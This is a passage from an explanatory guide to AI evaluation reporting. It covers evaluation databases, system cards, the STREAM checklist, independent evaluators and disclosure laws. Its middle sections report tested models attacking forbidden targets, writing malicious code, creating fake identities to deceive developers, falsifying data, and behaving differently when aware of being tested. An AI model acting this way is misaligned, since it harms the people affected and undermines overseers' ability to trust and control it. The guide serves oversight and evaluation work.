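The comparability flag ignores sampling error. On a test with 30 questions, two more correct answers raise the score by 6.7 points, which triggers the flag even if the difference is due to chance. On a test with 10,000 questions, a gap of 3 points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't trigger the flag.

The threshold is particularly unsuitable for rare failures. If an outside tester found that 1% of attacks on the shop's assistant succeeded and the shop reported 5%, the system would treat the results as consistent because they differ by only 4 points, even though one rate is five times the other. For results like these, a reader should compare the intervals or, better, the individual replies.

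Some of the flagged differences may come from how the software matches names. For "Llama 3.2" on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Hugging Face reports a score of 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reports 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different models. The software can also create a false disagreement by merging two different benchmarks, or hide a real one by splitting one benchmark into two, which makes it look as if only one organization reported each score.

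The number of flags also depends on how the system counts. For MMLU-Pro, Reuel and colleagues mention 6 models whose scores from several sources differ too much, but the website's panel for the benchmark, which they reproduce, shows 82 of 172. Anyone citing such a number should check the underlying records first.

### Why coverage is still uneven

Both projects work best for text-based tests of a single language model. Every Eval Ever only partly supports images, human preference ratings and systems with several agents. In red-teaming, if an attacker model writes new messages for every build, two runs may have no prompts in common to match by hash.

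Contributions to Every Eval Ever are voluntary, and the database contains what people have chosen to publish or what others could collect. About 71% of its runs came through alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most tested AI systems. A result may be missing only because nobody has uploaded it.

The EvalEval Coalition is trying to make participation more attractive. Contributors can send a record to Hugging Face's Community Evals, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. The coalition says organizations that submit through their own account get a "verified" mark. The mark shows who submitted the result, but readers still have to judge the test.

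Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. A developer could fill in all 28 fields for a benchmark whose answer key is wrong. Volunteers run the project, and if fewer than two active maintainers remain, it will receive only security fixes and corrections. The shop should therefore keep its own copy of every record it publishes, along with the original Inspect logs.

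## Reporting to the public, regulators and auditors

The shop can test its own assistant, but it didn't build the underlying language model, so it relies on the model report to learn how the maker tested the model. Regulators and auditors also use these reports, and the law now entitles some of them to details that the public doesn't get.

### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses, its test data and its results for different groups of people. McCaslin and colleagues call model cards the most widely adopted standard for reporting on models. Developers still use the name, but they now cite the results in these documents to support claims about how dangerous a model is.

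Two cards from September 2026 show what such a document covers. One is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and the other is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These are some of their main conclusions:

| Area | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | CB-1 (known weapons), but not CB-2 (novel weapons) | High, but not Critical |
| Hacking | No indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities | Critical, the first OpenAI model at this level |
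| AI research | Far from replacing the company's researchers | Below High |
| Misaligned behavior | Low risk of catastrophic harm | Fewer violations than GPT-5.6 Sol in most tests, but harder to monitor |

The biological ratings roughly correspond because both companies separate help with known threats from help with new ones. The hacking results are harder to compare because each company chose its own tests and defined its own levels. The cards also cover ordinary safety testing, such as how the models respond to users who mention self-harm and whether they follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

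Few people read a whole card, so both companies also publish something shorter. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a separate page with the card's opening summary. It reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The full card gives the counts, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol, and adds that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

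Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) likewise highlights that the model got the best score so far on the company's automated behavioral audit. Anthropic also reports in the card that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in coding and computer-use tests, which left out the extra safeguards that customers get. A company with its own safeguards would still want to know this before switching models.

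Readers also need to check which product a result belongs to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 because they are the same model with different safeguards. A test of Mythos could therefore misrepresent what a Fable customer can get the model to do.

Cards change after publication, too. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September and corrected its health scores on 22 September because the test had been misconfigured. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse readers. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists a score that changed from 70.7% to 70.6% and a commitment reworded from "all future models" to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the new wording matches the original commitment. Anyone who cites a card should give the version's date and keep a copy.

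The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for some of the reasoning behind its conclusion on misalignment. The report argues its case through a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then discusses how those claims could be wrong. It also covers unreleased models, which a card written for a product launch might never mention.

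### What a reader can check

One of the biological tests OpenAI ran on GPT-6 Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people usually pick up only in a laboratory. OpenAI wrote the questions with the company Gryphon Scientific and never published them. The test's threshold for concern is 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

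These percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. With those counts, a reader can work out how much the result depends on the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 38 of 60 (63%) | No |
| Leave out | 38 of 44 (86%) | Yes |
| Count as correct, OpenAI's method | 54 of 60 (90%) | Yes |

OpenAI's method is sensible for a safety test, because an attacker who gets past the refusals might receive correct answers. OpenAI used an automated check to identify refusals, and readers can work out how many mistakes would matter. If the check had mislabeled six wrong answers as refusals, the corrected score would still be 48 of 60, exactly at the threshold.

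The card doesn't include any of the questions, so readers can't check whether they are as obscure as OpenAI believes. Its description of the test also omits the number of experts behind the 80% figure. OpenAI suspects that the test has become too easy to separate new models from old ones, and is considering retiring it.

Elsewhere in the card, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, reports "refusal-corrected" scores that leave refusals out. OpenAI's "refusal-adjusted" scores count them as correct. Someone who compared the two without reading the definitions would overestimate how much the results disagree.

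Red-teaming results also depend on how the attacks were chosen. In one test, OpenAI sends each model a fixed set of attacks and reports how often it refuses. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier OpenAI models, so those models were bound to look weak next to the newer Astra. OpenAI points this out, and took half the prompts from an attacker model it hadn't used to train Astra. That makes Astra's high score better evidence that it can resist unfamiliar attacks, but the gap between old and new models still isn't a fair measure of progress.

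In its reporting on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic concludes that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research and development. The claim is clear enough that evidence could contradict it, but the evidence consists of internal measures. Outsiders can't observe how fast a company's researchers work or would have worked without AI.

Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before release, mainly on long and difficult tasks, to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its testing therefore makes the conclusion more plausible but does not confirm the figure of two. A reader who saw only the word "consistent" could easily mistake the testing for an independent check of the threshold.

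### Three reports marked against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) marked three developers' reports against STREAM, the checklist for biological and chemical tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers marked the report independently. All three then discussed the marks, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

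| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partially |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

The companies could improve by copying one another. If each criterion is judged by the report that handled it best, 8 of the 23 criteria were fully met and another 8 partially met. For example, only Gemini's report gave labeled confidence intervals for a virology test, but it lacked the human scores that the other two reports included.

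No report met the remaining seven criteria. The most notable omissions were a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

Reed and colleagues show how one missing detail can mislead. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, which suggested that the model hadn't improved. OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators later ran the harder version, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI wrote its report before the creators had published their recommended method, but it could have warned that the format might affect the result.

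Reed and colleagues add human expert scores to a chart from the Gemini report. Gemini beats the experts on three tests and roughly matches them on the other three. Readers could not see this in the original chart, which compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues disclose that their comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts took a harder version than Gemini did.

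The marks need some caution because all three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. But Reed and colleagues chose companies whose reports were among the most detailed and left out some whose reports contained too little to compare, so the average report from a leading developer was probably worse.

Some practices have since improved. In the Astra card, OpenAI uses the harder virology format and compares the model's score of 55.78% with the 22.1% average of 36 virology experts. It sets the threshold at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. However, its descriptions of the four tests for the High level include no sample questions, an omission Reed and colleagues also found in 2025.

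Later assessments of 2026 reports are less systematic. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI's card for that model disclosed little compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. Length is a poor measure, though, because a long card can still omit the one detail a reader needs. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objected that Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the company was relying on "vibes". This problem is more serious because better reporting can't fix it. Once every model gets nearly full marks, the conclusion depends on the company's judgment, and a reader can check only whether the reasons seem sound.

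### What independent evaluators add

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI tested models on extremely difficult hacking tasks, with an easier target planted outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. These results alone might suggest that the problem is solved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a different test of the same weakness. It told Astra to solve difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the tools and their results through an internal version of Petri, so Astra couldn't harm anyone. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). For example, it wrote malicious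 code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the developers. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

AISI's result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the situations differ, and OpenAI had warned that a clean result on two planted targets was limited evidence. But only the outside test showed how much Astra's behavior depends on the wording of the rules. The shop therefore has reason to state explicitly what its assistant may not do, and to block those actions in the tools.

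AISI is cautious about the 12% figure because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes noticed real flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the figure is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. AISI was running further experiments to find out.

The summary of AISI's work in OpenAI's card doesn't give the length of its access or the terms for publishing its findings. Other evaluators' summaries are more specific about some of their conditions:

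| Evaluator | Access and setup | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Near-final Astra for three days; high-volume testing with visible reasoning on two of them | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs | The model often recognized the tests |
| SecureBio | Pre-release Astra and a version trained not to refuse, with the safeguard filters off | Highest scores it had seen on two virology tests | Customers get a model with safeguards |
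| Irregular, a security company | Isolated environments without public internet access | Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges; Sol solved 34 | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |
| METR | Opus 5.5 through an API for 10 business days, with five tasks | Evidence on whether the model would speed up research | No test of alignment, and no check of Anthropic's thresholds |

Apollo's figure is low compared with Sol's 36 falsifications in 100 runs. But Apollo doesn't regard low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. The table of results doesn't include this caveat.

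METR worked on Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR could therefore reject a misleading edit, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed. Publishing the first draft or a list of the changes, when confidentiality allows, would let readers check.

### What the law requires

Developers once decided for themselves what to report, and several jurisdictions have now set minimum requirements.

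**European Union.** The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time they put a model on the European market. A short delay is allowed in some cases. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It must also include random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any available reports from external evaluators.

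This covers much of what Reed and colleagues could not find in the public reports. The AI Office can therefore receive sample material and the conditions under which the conclusion would change, even if the public never does. The Code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where that is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

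The AI Act also requires most makers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. If the shop operates in the EU, it can read the public card and also ask for this documentation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the Opus 5.5 card mentions alongside the company's own safety policy, is meant to comply with this law.

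Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of developers' compliance from 2028.

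| Rules | For the public | For the authority |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A summarized model report, where needed | The full model report and reports of serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | A report on each new frontier model; the safety framework and summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Summaries of risks from internal use; critical safety incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Information on safety protocols | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |

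The public card is still needed under all of these rules, because a regulator has limited staff and no duty to answer the shop's questions about which model to buy.

### How much to disclose

Some details are dangerous to publish. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke into a widely used browser and an operating system through previously unknown flaws. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI withholds the product names and the attack methods because the flaws may still be unfixed.

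This is a good reason to withhold the details, but doing so makes one of the card's most serious claims hard to check. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, while OpenAI reports successes against a browser and an operating system that it describes as hardened. The two may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI, whose setup used up to 64 subagents, may have given the model more time and computing power. Outsiders can't tell without the targets' names and configurations. OpenAI could commit to publishing these once the makers have fixed the flaws and users have installed the updates, since the danger mostly ends then.

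Reed and colleagues point out that a private test keeps most of its benefit when one example question is published, so wanting to keep test questions out of training data doesn't justify publishing none. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to withhold prompts and scaffolds, which may have taken months to develop. Even then, a company can report how long it spent on elicitation and which limits it set without revealing the method.

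Lack of time is a weaker justification for many omissions. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules. But some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, are already in the paper that introduced the benchmark and could be copied in minutes. Collecting new human baselines or repeating runs would take far more work.

The case for disclosure rests partly on examples from other industries. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years while patients kept taking it. Disclosure also lets more readers check for honest mistakes, which are more likely when several teams are working to meet a launch date.

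Their other example, Volkswagen, shows the limits of disclosure. The company manipulated the emissions tests, so a more detailed report of the results might not have exposed it. Somebody had to test the cars independently. For the same reason, no checklist for a public report can replace outside access to the model and the logs.

The current arrangements divide the information among different readers, and each leaves the public something to take on trust:

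| Arrangement | Example | What the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted public version | California allows redactions for trade secrets and security; the developer must describe and justify them, and keep the original for five years | That the stated reasons are genuine |
| Full version for an authority | The EU's AI Office receives the model report | That officials have the time and skill to question it |
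| Evaluator or auditor with access | METR's test of Opus 5.5; Illinois's audits from 2028 | That the terms let the auditor find problems and report them |

According to Anthropic's August report, recent changes to its safety policy cover the scope and transparency of redactions. A useful redaction notice gives the reason for the redaction, the subject of the missing passage, and who has read the original.

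An auditor reviewing the 1,140 attempts from the shop's red-teaming exercise should choose which ones to read at random, without telling the shop in advance. If the shop chooses, even an honest team will tend to pick the attempts it understands best.
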